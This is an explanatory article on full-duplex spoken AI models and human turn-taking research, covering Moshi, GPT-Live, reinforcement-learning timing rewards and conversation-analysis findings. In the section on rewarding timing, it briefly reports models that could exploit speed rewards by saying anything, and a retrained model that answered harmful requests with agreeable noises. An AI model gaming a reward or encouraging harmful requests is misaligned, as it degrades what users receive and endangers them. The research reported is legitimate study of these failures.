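# Full-duplex spoken AI and human turn-taking

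## What full-duplex voice AI is and how conversation is organised

A full-duplex voice model is an AI model that keeps processing incoming sound while it produces its own. With earlier voice assistants, the person spoke, then the machine answered. People rarely talk to each other in such an orderly way. They answer within a fraction of a second, murmur "mhm" over each other's sentences, stop when someone interrupts, and change their minds halfway through a request. Engineers are trying to build full-duplex models that can take part in this kind of conversation. Much of the vocabulary for judging these models comes from conversation analysis, a field in which sociologists began studying how people manage such conversations half a century earlier.

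A caller to a rail enquiry line asks, "When's the last train to Leeds on", stops for a second to look at a calendar, and finishes with "Sunday?" The system begins to read out the time. The caller murmurs "mhm" while it is speaking, then spots a mistake and says, "Sorry, Saturday."

A system that waits for silence can go wrong at each of these points. The one-second pause after "on" is long enough to count as the end of a turn, so the system starts answering, probably about today's trains, and talks over the word "Sunday". It registers the "mhm" only as sound. Depending on its settings, it either ignores the "mhm", along with anything else the caller says before the answer is over, or stops mid-sentence as if the caller had asked something new. After the correction, it has to wait for another silence before it can start again.

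A full-duplex model receives the caller's audio continuously, even while it is speaking. If it works as its makers intend, it stays quiet after "on", gives the Sunday time, keeps talking through the "mhm", and stops at "Sorry, Saturday" to give the Saturday train instead. The design doesn't guarantee this, because a model that receives the "mhm" can still mistake it for an interruption.

### Three ways to build a talking machine

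In a cascaded system, one model transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) acknowledges that information could get lost between the models and that the replies were slow and stilted. A turn-based speech model, such as ChatGPT's later Advanced Voice Mode, is a single model that takes in and produces audio. That makes it faster, but it still waits for the user's turn to end before it answers. A full-duplex model does not have to wait. The name comes from telecommunications, and *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, makes the usual comparison between a telephone, on which both parties can transmit at once, and a walkie-talkie, on which they have to alternate.

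The walkie-talkie comparison makes the older systems sound slightly better than they were. Someone using a walkie-talkie releases a button, and often says "over". Someone talking to a voice assistant does neither, so the system has to guess when the turn has ended, a decision engineers call endpointing. Advanced Voice Mode guessed from silence, and OpenAI says that a brief pause or some background noise could trigger it. Developers using the earlier Gemini 3.1 Flash Live can make it wait longer by raising the silence setting to two seconds, but it will then be slower to answer every time the user has finished, according to a reply in *Live API / Realtime / Audio*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

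Full-duplex processing doesn't make this guess unnecessary, though *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* claims it does. A second of silence after "on" is still ambiguous, and something still has to decide whether to speak. The difference is that the model processing the words now also decides the timing. According to OpenAI, it does so many times per second, choosing each time whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a software tool. It can therefore back out of a bad guess almost immediately. The three labels describe how a system works internally, not how well it behaves, and a carefully tuned turn-based model could be more pleasant to talk to than a clumsy full-duplex one.

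### Where the models are in use

OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, on 8 July 2026. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the launch, describes both as full-duplex. GPT-Live-1 became the default in ChatGPT Voice for Go, Plus and Pro subscribers, and the mini version became the default for free users. In September OpenAI moved Go subscribers to the mini version. Both models send hard questions to a separate reasoning model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keep the conversation going until the answer comes back.

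It is harder to say how many people talk to them. OpenAI's launch announcement reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation", but that includes people using dictation, which turns speech into typed text and involves no turn-taking. The figure also dates from launch day, when most of those people could not yet have used GPT-Live, so it mainly indicates the size of the potential audience.

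OpenAI opened the model to other companies on 10 September through its API, which lets developers put a model inside their own products. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) sets the price at five cents a minute and adds support for telephone lines, for which restaurant bookings and customer service are the obvious uses. It also reports that Speak, a company with an AI language tutor, found that the new model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than turn-based systems had. This is an early result from a customer, published in the seller's announcement with no explanation of how Speak counted interruptions. Still, a silence timer would serve language learners worst, because they hesitate a great deal.

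GPT-Live-1.1 followed, arriving in ChatGPT Voice on 15 October along with a mini version named Quip, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Developers got GPT-Live-1.1 on 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. A full-duplex model keeps computing when nobody is talking, and the developer pays for it. In a new standby mode described in the same report, the model stops computing after 5 to 60 seconds without speech from either side but keeps the line open, and the price falls from five cents a minute to two.

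Other labs built full-duplex voice models before OpenAI. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* traces the idea to Moshi, which the laboratory Kyutai released in 2024 and described as the "first real-time full-duplex spoken large language model". Nvidia built PersonaPlex on Moshi and released it in January 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Also before OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab paired a conversational model with a background reasoner, which is the other half of OpenAI's design.

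It is less clear whether Google's current models are full-duplex. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced them on 15 September as the company's "most advanced live dialogue models yet". The Extended Thinking version powers the Gemini Live app (Li, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*). On its product page, *Live dialogue*, Google DeepMind says the technology knows "precisely when to talk – and when to stay silent" and can handle background tasks while speaking, but it does not call the models full-duplex there. Google's Thor Schaeff explains in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (thorwebdev, 2026) that the model handles these tasks by calling other software while it continues to stream speech to the user. This is a separate ability from listening while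 talking, which is what full-duplex means, and a system could have either one without the other.

### How conversation analysts study talk

The sociologist Harvey Sacks and his colleagues Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed conversation analysis in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Its practitioners study audio and video recordings of real encounters, such as family meals, phone calls and visits to the doctor. They distrust invented examples. They also distrust people's memories of how they talk, because almost nobody remembers details such as a half-second of silence before a "yes".

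Jefferson devised a transcription system that records how people speak as well as what they say. Her transcripts give the length of silences, mark where speech overlaps with square brackets, and use colons for stretched sounds and other symbols for pitch, loudness and speed. These details, which a tidied transcript would leave out, matter because participants respond to them. People tend to accept an invitation promptly and to decline one after a delay, often with a "well" and an excuse, so a listener may sense a refusal before the other person speaks.

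Analysts look for a pattern in a collection of similar moments, then for evidence that the speakers themselves are guided by it. Much of that evidence comes from the next turn. If one person says "it's cold in here" and another gets up to close the window, the second person has shown both the speaker and the analysts that they took the remark as a request. Exceptions are just as useful. When someone repeats a question that met silence, or apologises for cutting in, the reaction shows that the pattern is a norm and not just a habit, which a count alone could not show.

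This difference matters for machines. A model can learn habits of timing from enough recordings. But if people take silence after a question as reluctance and talking over someone as rudeness, a voice with bad timing may convey things that nobody designed it to convey, at least to listeners who hold it to human norms. Whether listeners do this needs to be tested. The method is good at showing what a silence does in a particular conversation but poor at establishing how long silences usually are, so researchers had to start measuring and counting.

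### The rules of 1974

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) set out to explain how people in conversation mostly speak one at a time, with only short silences between speakers. They do this without agreeing beforehand who will speak, in what order or for how long.

Their explanation starts with the turn-constructional unit, a stretch of talk that listeners can recognise as possibly a whole turn. It may be a sentence, a clause, a phrase ("by the door") or a single word ("yes"). Listeners can usually tell in advance where a unit will end from its grammar, its melody and its role in the conversation. For example, "when I get home" is a complete answer to "when will you ring her?" but an unfinished sentence almost anywhere else. Face to face, listeners can also use gaze and gesture, though telephone calls show that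 people can manage without them. Scholars still argue about which of these cues matters most.

The end of each unit is a transition-relevance place, a point where the turn could be complete and another person may properly start. At each one, the following rules apply in order:

1. If the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, for instance by name or by a look, that person has the right and the obligation to speak.
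2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue.

When the current speaker continues, all the rules apply again at the next transition-relevance place. An invented conversation between three friends illustrates each rule. Numbers in parentheses show the length of silences in seconds.

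| Line | Speaker | Talk | What the rules allow next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | We still need a driver for Saturday. (0.4) | Ana has selected nobody and nobody starts, so Ana may continue (rule 3) |
| 2 | Ana | Ben, are you free? | Ana has selected Ben, who now has to answer (rule 1) |
| 3 | Ben | I am if (0.9) if the car's back. | Ben has selected nobody, so anyone may start (rule 2), and Chloe does |
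| 4 | Chloe | It came back this morning. | Chloe has selected nobody, so the choice is open again |

The first silence, after "Saturday", falls at a transition-relevance place, so Ben or Chloe could have spoken during those 0.4 seconds. If one of them had, it would have been a gap, a silence between two speakers' turns. Because Ana spoke again, it became a pause, a silence inside one speaker's turn. The silence in line 3 is more than twice as long, but it doesn't give the others an opening to speak. Ben could have stopped after "I am", which is a complete answer, but he went straight on to "if" before hesitating. The others wait because he has promised to say more.

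Suppose a system with a silence timer took Chloe's place. With the timer set to 0.6 seconds, the system would stay quiet during the silence where anyone was free to speak, but speak during the one where nobody was. At 0.3 seconds, it would speak during both. At one second, it would not interrupt Ben, but it would respond late after every finished turn, including the one Chloe answered at once. No setting gets all of this right, because the length of a silence doesn't reliably show whether a turn is over. People seem to rely on whether the unit is complete, and they predict its end early enough to leave gaps that average around 200 milliseconds.

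The rules also explain why a little overlap is normal. Under Rule 2, whoever starts first gets the turn, so anyone who wants it has a reason to start early, sometimes on the previous speaker's last syllable. An engineer who tried to remove all overlap would be removing something that happens when turn-taking works well.

In the rail enquiry call, the caller's "on" is not a transition-relevance place, but "Sunday?" is, and because it is a question, it selects the system to speak next. The caller's "Mhm" is not an attempt to take the turn, but "Sorry, Saturday" is. The caller says it before the system's answer could be complete, because they have a mistake to fix and waiting would waste everyone's time.

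Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson meant their 1974 model for informal conversation. Courtrooms, news interviews and meetings have different turn-taking arrangements, and even among friends, someone who wants to tell a long story generally needs the others' go-ahead first. Restaurant booking calls and language lessons fall somewhere between informal conversation and institutional settings, so the 1974 rules are a reasonable but perhaps inexact yardstick for a voice model there. For example, a tutor who waits three seconds for a learner's answer is being patient, but a friend who waited that long would seem distracted.

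### Behaviour, response and risk

Researchers can test whether full-duplex models reproduce this behaviour by timing their replies, counting how often they start speaking when the user pauses, and checking whether they keep talking through an "mhm" but stop for a correction.

How people respond to a voice AI's timing is a separate question, and harder to isolate. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that in OpenAI's launch tests, human raters who held matched conversations of five to ten minutes preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, and preferred the mini version 69.2% of the time. These preferences may not be due to timing, because OpenAI had also remastered the voices and added a much stronger reasoning model, so raters may simply have been getting better answers. Measuring the effect of timing requires changing it while keeping the voice, wording and content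 the same, and few studies do this.

Humanlike turn-taking in a voice AI would become a problem if the timing led listeners to credit the machine with feelings or understanding it lacks, or to accept claims they would have doubted in print. It would also be a problem if the system produced speech so quickly that a safety check could catch a dangerous sentence only after the listener had heard it. Taking turns like a person, and being liked for it, is not harmful in itself.

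## How a model listens and speaks at the same time

OpenAI has published little about how GPT-Live works internally. Kyutai documented Moshi in detail in 2024, which makes it the best full-duplex model to study. Newer models give far better answers, but several use Moshi's architecture, and most of the others are easiest to understand by how they differ from it.

### Moshi, one frame at a time

A language model predicts the next item, or token, in a sequence from the tokens before it. A text model picks its tokens from a fixed list of words and word fragments. Sound has no such list, so Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, created one by building Mimi, a codec (software that compresses sound and reconstructs it). Mimi cuts speech into 80-millisecond frames (12.5 per second) and describes each frame with eight tokens, each from its own list of 2,048. The first token mostly captures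 what the person said, because they trained Mimi to make this token match the output of an existing model that is good at telling speech sounds apart. The other seven capture how it sounded, including the voice and the recording conditions.

Moshi works on parallel streams of tokens, eight for the user's voice and eight for its own. It also writes out the words it is speaking in a text stream that Kyutai calls the Inner Monologue, so each frame has 17 tokens. The text token comes first and guides the audio tokens that follow. In Kyutai's tests, the text stream was among the design choices that most improved the quality of the speech. Moshi does not transcribe the user's speech, because doing so live would be difficult and would require the separate speech recogniser that Kyutai wanted to avoid.

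In Moshi, a large network runs once per frame and condenses the conversation so far. It started out as Helium, Kyutai's own text model with 7 billion parameters, which gives Moshi its general knowledge. A much smaller network then generates the new frame's tokens one after another. This split makes live speech practical. If a single network produced every audio token in turn, it would need 30,000 steps for five minutes of one voice, while Moshi's large network needs 3,750.

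In training, Moshi learns to predict the user's tokens as well as its own. In a live conversation, the software replaces the predicted user tokens with what the microphone picked up. Moshi can listen while speaking simply because the software does this every 80 milliseconds, whether or not Moshi is talking.

Moshi produces a frame of sound at every step, so it has to predict silence as well as speech. When it isn't speaking, the frames decode to a nearly silent waveform and the text stream fills with a padding token. A second special token marks the end of the padding just before each word. Padding is common even during speech (about 65% of the text tokens in conversational English), because most words last longer than a frame. If a developer forces the end-of-padding token, Moshi starts talking immediately, so much of its apparent decision to take a turn depends on a single text token.

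The end of the caller's question in the rail enquiry might look like this inside Moshi. The frames are invented, and each voice's eight tokens are grouped in one column.

| Frame | Caller's voice | Moshi's text | Moshi's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | end of "Sunday?" | padding | near-silence |
| 2 | silence | padding | near-silence |
| 3 | silence | end of padding | near-silence |
| 4 | silence | "The" | start of "the" |
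| 5 | silence | end of padding | rest of "the" |
| 6 | silence | "last" | start of "last" |

The table doesn't mark where one turn ends and the next begins. If the caller said "Sorry, Saturday" a few frames later, both voice columns would contain speech for a while, and Moshi would keep predicting as before.

### Two or three chances per gap

A gap of 200 milliseconds, roughly the human average, lasts two and a half of Moshi's frames, so the model gets two or three chances to start speaking during it.

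Moshi also needs time to react. Défossez and colleagues put its theoretical latency at 160 milliseconds, with 80 to collect a frame and another 80 because the acoustic tokens run one frame behind the rest. In practice they measured 200. They compare the theoretical figure with an average human response time of 230 milliseconds across ten languages. At a latency of 200 milliseconds, anything Moshi says 200 milliseconds after the caller's last word can depend only on sound from before the caller stopped, not on the silence that followed. To answer that quickly, the model has to predict the end of the turn from the words and intonation leading up to it, as people seem to do.

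The harder case is the caller's one-second pause after "Leeds on". It contains 12 or 13 frames, and the model should wait in every one. If it had a 2% chance of wrongly starting to speak in each frame, independently of the others, it would interrupt more than a fifth of such pauses. Real predictions aren't independent, but having to choose so often does make this design fragile. A model like Moshi samples its tokens, drawing them at random according to its predicted probabilities. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) points out that nothing in plain sampling keeps these draws consistent with one another. A single stray word while the model should be listening creates a sequence unlike anything in its training, which the model then has to continue.

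### Other ways to arrange the streams

*Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2022) introduced dGSLM, Moshi's one real forerunner. dGSLM was trained on 2,000 hours of telephone conversations, with each speaker on a separate channel and no text. Its two linked networks generated both sides of a conversation, including laughter and overlapping speech. In the notation of *NTPP* (2025), dGSLM learned the joint probability of both voices, p(A, B), while Moshi in use predicts one voice given the other, p(B | A). dGSLM showed that a model could learn turn-taking from raw recordings, but it couldn't run live, and without a text model behind it, its speech had little meaningful content.

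Moshi's parallel streams fixed both problems, but training this kind of model from scratch typically takes millions of hours of audio, according to *BayLing-Duplex* (Fang, Guo and Feng, 2026), and few university groups can afford that. BayLing-Duplex instead adapts GLM-4-Voice, an existing turn-based speech model with 9 billion parameters, to read the whole conversation as a single sequence of 0.8-second blocks. Each block holds ten tokens of the user's speech, then five of text, then ten of the model's own speech. Four extra tokens in the text part mark silence, the start of a reply, a reply whose text is complete but whose sound is still playing, and the end of a reply. The model therefore starts or stops talking the same way it picks a word, and ordinary language-model software can train and run it. Fine-tuning took only 400,000 synthetic dialogues, although GLM-4-Voice had already been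 trained on millions of hours of audio.

BayLing-Duplex began its reply within three seconds in 92% of tests, compared with 72% for Moshi. GPT-4o rated its spoken answers 3.39 out of 5 and Moshi's 2.17, though much of the difference in ratings probably comes from BayLing-Duplex's newer base model. A fairer comparison is with a turn-based version that Fang and colleagues trained on the same data, which scored about the same as BayLing-Duplex on three sets of questions. Learning to listen continuously therefore seems to have reduced the quality of the answers only slightly, if at all.

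BayLing-Duplex gives up speed. It cannot respond in less than 0.8 seconds, four times the usual human gap, and it would make no decision during three out of four human-length gaps. If the user interrupts in the middle of a block, the model finishes the block first. A three-second limit for a successful reply is too loose to reveal these delays. Blocks can be shorter, as in *D2* (2026), which describes a similar conversion of a turn-based model with chunks of 80 to 100 milliseconds. Interleaving also roughly doubles the sequence length and fills much of the sequence with silence, which takes up memory and computation.

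Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise that last objection in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, which examines where the user's speech should enter the language model. They trained two versions of one system in the same way. One merges the user's stream with the model's own at every step, as Moshi does. The other keeps the user's speech in a separate memory, which the language model accesses through additional layers (cross-attention). The merged version answered spoken questions better. But if it failed to stop in time when a user interrupted, the user's words got mixed into the sentence it was producing, and it could become incoherent. In the rail call, "Saturday" would appear in the middle of the Sunday timetable. The version with a separate memory largely avoided this failure.

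*An LLM Is All You Need* aims to reduce the number of decisions the model makes. It starts from Qwen3-Omni, a multimodal model that normally talks in turns, and adds word-level full-duplex conversation in four training stages without changing the original model's parameters. This approach is attractive because it needs less training. SyncLLM, an earlier conversion of a text model, needed 212,000 hours of synthetic dialogue, and heavy training on speech can also erase a text model's knowledge. English speech contains only three or four text tokens a second, so a model that works in words has fewer chances to make a wrong choice than one that works in frames, though presumably also fewer chances to react.

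*DiffuPlex* (Kim, 2026) keeps the 80-millisecond frames but avoids computing each one separately. A parallel-stream model runs its large network at every frame, even through long stretches in which little changes. In 38 hours of recorded phone calls, only one person was talking during 95.3% of the time that contained speech. DiffuPlex therefore predicts up to 16 frames of both voices at once. It fills in masked positions together instead of one after another, a method borrowed from diffusion models, and plays the frames it is most confident about. Meanwhile, it compares the user's real speech with the prediction, and if the two diverge, it discards the frames it hasn't yet played.

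Kim tested two settings. The cautious one skips ahead only while the model predicts it will stay silent. It ran 1.46 times as fast as the original, and listeners rated the speech about as natural (3.92 on a five-point scale, against 3.93). The bolder setting also drafts the model's own speech ahead of time. It ran only slightly faster, at 1.59 times the original speed, and its naturalness rating fell to 3.54, so the cautious setting seems the better choice. In both settings the model took slightly longer to respond to an interruption, about 0.33 to 0.35 seconds instead of 0.28.

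### Handing hard questions to another model

The frame clock also limits how clever the talking model can be. A Moshi-style model must complete each step in 80 milliseconds, which rules out a model that reasons for ten seconds before answering.

This is why OpenAI had GPT-Live hand hard questions to a background model. At launch, the "Instant" setting used GPT-5.5 Instant for this, while the "Medium" and "High" settings used GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-Live can have several such tasks running at once, and OpenAI can switch to a better background model without rebuilding the voice model. Kyutai's *MoshiRAG* (2026) does the same for looking up facts.

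Delegating the search to a second model creates problems that a single model doesn't have. Suppose the rail caller asks for the cheapest route with no more than one change. While the search runs, the voice model has to say something before it has the answer. It can safely say "Let me check", but not "There should be plenty of those", because the search may find none. If the caller adds "actually, make it Saturday" during the search, the correction has to reach the model doing the search. OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't explain how GPT-Live manages this. Delegation also complicates safety checks because there are two models to monitor.

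Some researchers are pursuing a similar separation inside a single model. *Hierarchical Acoustic-Semantic Modeling* attributes the weaker answers of full-duplex models to a conflict in training, where learning to produce sound and learning to produce meaning require different changes to the same parameters. It proposes giving each task its own parameters in the deeper layers. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) presents a different model also named Diffuplex, which separates conversational control from the production of meaning so that the part that works out what to say needn't keep pace with the audio frames.

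### Where the timing comes from

Moshi learned its timing from the conversations it trained on, not from a rule to wait 200 milliseconds. Suitable recordings are scarce because training a full-duplex model requires each speaker to be on their own channel. Most recordings mix all the speakers into one track, which makes overlapping speech hard to separate.

Kyutai had 7 million hours of ordinary audio for Moshi but only 2,000 hours of two-channel conversation. These were the Fisher recordings, phone calls between strangers who had been given a topic to discuss. dGSLM had been trained on the same corpus. To get more two-channel audio, Kyutai used software to identify who was speaking when in the ordinary recordings, then split each track in two. The result had no overlapping speech, and whoever wasn't speaking was completely silent, so the model learned little from it about real turn-taking.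 In January 2026, *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) reported that there were still no large full-duplex datasets of better than telephone quality. Seamless Interaction, a 4,000-hour corpus with separate channels, partly fills this gap, though professional actors improvised part of it.

Developers make up the shortfall with synthetic dialogue. A language model writes a script, speech synthesis reads it out, and software places the two voices on a timeline. Kyutai made more than 20,000 hours this way, giving the scriptwriting model instructions such as "Use some backchanneling. Use short turns." The weakness is that somebody has to choose the timing, so a model trained on this data learns its designers' idea of a conversation, including any mistakes in it. In the BayLing-Duplex data, the assistant always answers 0.8 seconds after the user finishes, and when interrupted it stops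 after a random delay of 0.8 to 2 seconds. Lu and colleagues picked backchannels from a list of words and inserted them into existing conversations.

*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that training on real recordings helps. The first version of PersonaPlex, Nvidia's model built on Moshi, learned from 2,250 hours of synthetic dialogue. For the public release, the team added 1,217 hours of Fisher calls. The released model took the floor in 36% of artificial test pauses, down from 58%, and produced about 2.5 backchannels a minute, up from 1.5. It was also a little worse at taking the floor after finished turns (91%, down from 99%). The team changed the synthetic voices and the speech synthesiser at the same time, so the real calls may not explain all of these differences.

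Prompts give developers more direct control. Before a conversation starts, a developer gives PersonaPlex a short voice sample and a written description of a role, such as a health insurance agent with three plans to sell. The model then speaks in that role and voice. F-Actor extends this to conversational behaviour by letting the prompt specify who speaks first and how many times the model should backchannel and interrupt. Training it took only about 2,000 hours of synthetic speech and two days on four graphics processors. Specifying these counts could be useful, since a language tutor and a talk-show host shouldn't interrupt equally often. But a count doesn't control timing, so five "mhm"s in the wrong places would still satisfy the prompt.

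### Rewarding good timing

Ordinary training, which teaches a model to predict the next token, is a poor way to teach it when to speak, because a reply that starts a second late can still consist almost entirely of well-predicted tokens. Developers have therefore turned to methods that evaluate whole stretches of behaviour. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues assembled more than 150,000 pairs of better and worse responses, covering both content and timing, and trained a full-duplex model to prefer the better ones (*Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, 2025).

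The most thorough attempt so far is from Kyutai. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, applied reinforcement learning to Moshi and PersonaPlex. They cut short clips from recorded human conversations, up to 2,000 for each type of behaviour, according to the model card for Kyutai's *moshika-rl-seamless*. They then played one speaker's side to the model and had it produce several different continuations. Each continuation received a reward r, and training made it more or less likely depending on how it compared with the others from the same clip:

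advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

A further term in the training objective penalised the model for drifting too far from its original state. The rewards were as follows:

- **Pauses.** The human speaker hesitates but keeps the floor. The model scores only if it stays quiet throughout, apart from very brief sounds.
- **Finished turns.** The sooner the model replies, the higher its reward.
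- **Backchannels.** The model scores for short sounds close to where the human listener in the recording made one. The reward is the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the matches, FN the backchannels that the model missed, and FP its unmatched sounds and any longer speech over the user.
- **Interruptions.** The sooner the model responds after the user's interruption ends, the higher its reward.

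A model could do very well on finished turns and interruptions by saying anything at all. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *ASPIRin* that standard reinforcement learning on timing ruins the content of the speech, which collapses into repetition. Their remedy reduces the model's vocabulary during this training to two options, speaking and staying silent, so that the rewards affect when it speaks but not which words it chooses.

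Ohashi and colleagues added a large language model as a judge. Software transcribes both sides of the clip, and the model scores the reply on a three-point scale for relevance and naturalness. They standardise this score and the speed score separately within each group, then add them with equal weight, so that the score that varies more doesn't dominate the total.

Training with the judge raised GPT-4o's rating of the relevance of Moshi's answers after an interruption from 3.44 to 3.58 on a scale of 0 to 5. Without the judge, the same training lowered the rating to 3.05. When the pause clips were left out, Moshi replied to finished turns faster than ever, in 0.05 seconds, but took the floor in 74% of pauses instead of 42%. In a comparison run reported in *HiPLEX* (2026), the same basic algorithm made Moshi take the floor after 99% of finished turns, up from 39%, but also in every artificial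 pause.

Training with all the rewards improved both models on nearly every measure. The table shows how the versions that Ohashi and colleagues trained on Seamless Interaction scored on Full-Duplex-Bench, a standard set of recorded tests.

| Measure | Moshi before | Moshi after | PersonaPlex before | PersonaPlex after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover rate, artificial pauses (lower is better) | 44.5% | 30.7% | 48.2% | 35.0% |
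| Takeover rate, pauses in real conversations (lower is better) | 52.8% | 46.3% | 44.4% | 35.6% |
| Takeover rate, finished turns (higher is better) | 73.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Response time after a finished turn | 0.16 s | 0.16 s | 0.22 s | 0.09 s |
| Backchannels per minute | 4.4 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Response time after an interruption | 1.38 s | 0.41 s | 0.27 s | 0.22 s |
| Relevance after an interruption (0 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.50 | 4.53 |

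Both models became less likely to speak during pauses and more likely to speak after finished turns. This is encouraging because a model that simply talked more, or less, would have improved on one measure and got worse on the other. Still, even the better model speaks during more than a third of the pauses, so it would often interrupt the caller looking at a calendar.

The speed reward also trains a model to reply as fast as possible rather than to match human timing. Because the reward never treats a reply as too quick, PersonaPlex ended up answering in 0.09 seconds, less than half the human average. People use delay to signal reluctance, and this reward doesn't teach a model to do the same.

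The size of the improvement depends a good deal on the test set-up. Ohashi and colleagues put three seconds of silence at the start of each recording so that Moshi could say its opening line before the user began. They found that Moshi took the floor in 44.5% of the artificial pauses, while Kim found 99% in the same pauses. The opening line may explain much of the difference. In Kim's tests, the training reduced PersonaPlex's rate in these pauses only from 30.7% to 29.9%. Kim also had people rate the conversations, which Ohashi and colleagues had not done. On conversations containing an interruption, listeners gave the trained PersonaPlex 4.09 for conversational quality and the original 4.10. Interruptions were already PersonaPlex's strength, so a difference might have been easier to hear in other conversations, but the result is still reason to doubt that the benchmark gains make conversations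 noticeably better.

It is also unclear how well the training carries over to live use. *CharDuplex* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning for full-duplex models has relied mainly on prerecorded speech. A recorded speaker can't react to the model. Ohashi and colleagues did test their models in live conversations with another AI, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and turn-taking scores rose in almost every case. But GPT-Realtime kept breaking off when it heard a backchannel or slight noise, so they stopped sending it the model's audio while it was speaking. Its behavior therefore doesn't show how a partner would react to hearing "mhm" while speaking.

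The training could also change more than timing. In conversations where the user asks for something harmful, PersonaPlex trained on the Fisher calls scored 8 to 9% lower than the original model on following instructions and handling the danger. The original had not refused reliably either, but it had kept up a structured conversation. In the example Ohashi and colleagues print, the retrained model answers a harmful request with "Yeah" and other encouraging noises. They suspect it picked up the agreeable manner of strangers chatting on the phone. The version trained on Seamless Interaction showed no such overall decline.

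## Gaps and pauses: deciding when to start speaking

Kyutai's speed reward gave the fastest reply the highest score. People also answer fast, but their speed varies with the language, the question and the answer they give. Some turns that sound finished don't need an answer.

### How long people wait

In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes/no questions in video recordings of everyday talk in ten languages to find out whether quick answers are a local custom. The average delay was 208 milliseconds. Japanese speakers were fastest at 7 milliseconds and Danish speakers slowest at 469, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, which reviews the study. In every language, people confirmed faster than they disconfirmed, and they answered faster when the questioner was looking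 at them or when the answer included a nod or a headshake.

Levinson and Torreira (2015) note in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* that Stivers and colleagues counted a nod or an audible breath as the start of an answer, so these delays differ slightly from those a caller would hear on the phone. A voice model that began its first word after 208 milliseconds would therefore start speaking a little sooner than the people in the recordings. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports that in Dutch the gaps after questions did not differ significantly from those in a random sample of speaker changes, so yes/no questions may not be a special case.

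Some communities wait longer. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, the average gap between question and answer was 0.75 seconds, about 50% longer than in the slowest of the ten languages. That average comes from only 62 question-answer pairs, which were timed using a different method. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages in which the average gap between turns was much shorter, at 59 milliseconds.

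Averages like these depend heavily on what researchers count. Because speakers often overlap, many researchers measure gaps and overlaps on one scale, the floor-transfer offset. This is the time from the end of one speaker's turn to the start of the next speaker's, and it is negative when they overlap. In *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, Heldner and Edlund (2010) plotted these offsets for Dutch conversations, and for Scottish English and Swedish conversations in which one person guided another along a route on a map. Across 43,374 Dutch speaker changes, the most common offset was a gap of about 200 milliseconds, but 40% of the changes were overlaps. Only 0.4% had neither a gap nor an overlap, to within 10 milliseconds.

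The mean offset in the Dutch data was 8 milliseconds and the median was 111. Leaving out the overlaps raises the mean to 424. Someone could quote any of these numbers as the typical human gap. A model that always answered after 200 milliseconds would match the peak of the distribution but miss nearly all of its spread.

### Predicting the end of a turn

In 41 to 45% of speaker changes, the gap was longer than 200 milliseconds, which is about the minimum time a person needs to make a sound in response to a signal. In those cases, the next speaker could simply have reacted to hearing the other person stop, or to the melody of the last word. Heldner and Edlund concluded that a machine that only reacts might therefore manage a good part of ordinary conversation.

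Levinson and Torreira reply that 200 milliseconds is far too short for a listener to react to silence. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silences of up to 180 milliseconds, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise that the speaker has stopped. Producing a single prepared vowel then takes another 200 milliseconds. Choosing between two prepared replies takes 350 instead, which brings the total to about 550 milliseconds, but 70 to 82% of replies come within 500.

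Planning the words takes longer still. In experiments, people take about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture. They need roughly 175 to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, 80 to retrieve its sounds, 125 to arrange them into syllables and 145 to prepare the mouth movements. Planning a sentence that describes a simple scene takes about 1,500 milliseconds. So if a one-word answer starts 200 milliseconds after a question ends, the speaker probably began planning it at least 400 milliseconds before the question ended.

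Levinson and Torreira conclude that people work out early what response the speaker wants, prepare a reply while still listening, and hold it back until they hear signs that the turn is ending. A quiz experiment by Bögels and colleagues supports the claim that people prepare early. Participants heard questions whose answer became clear early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") or only at the end ("Which character from the famous movies is also called 007?"). Brain recordings showed signs of speech planning within half a second of the answer becoming clear, even when the question continued for another second or more.

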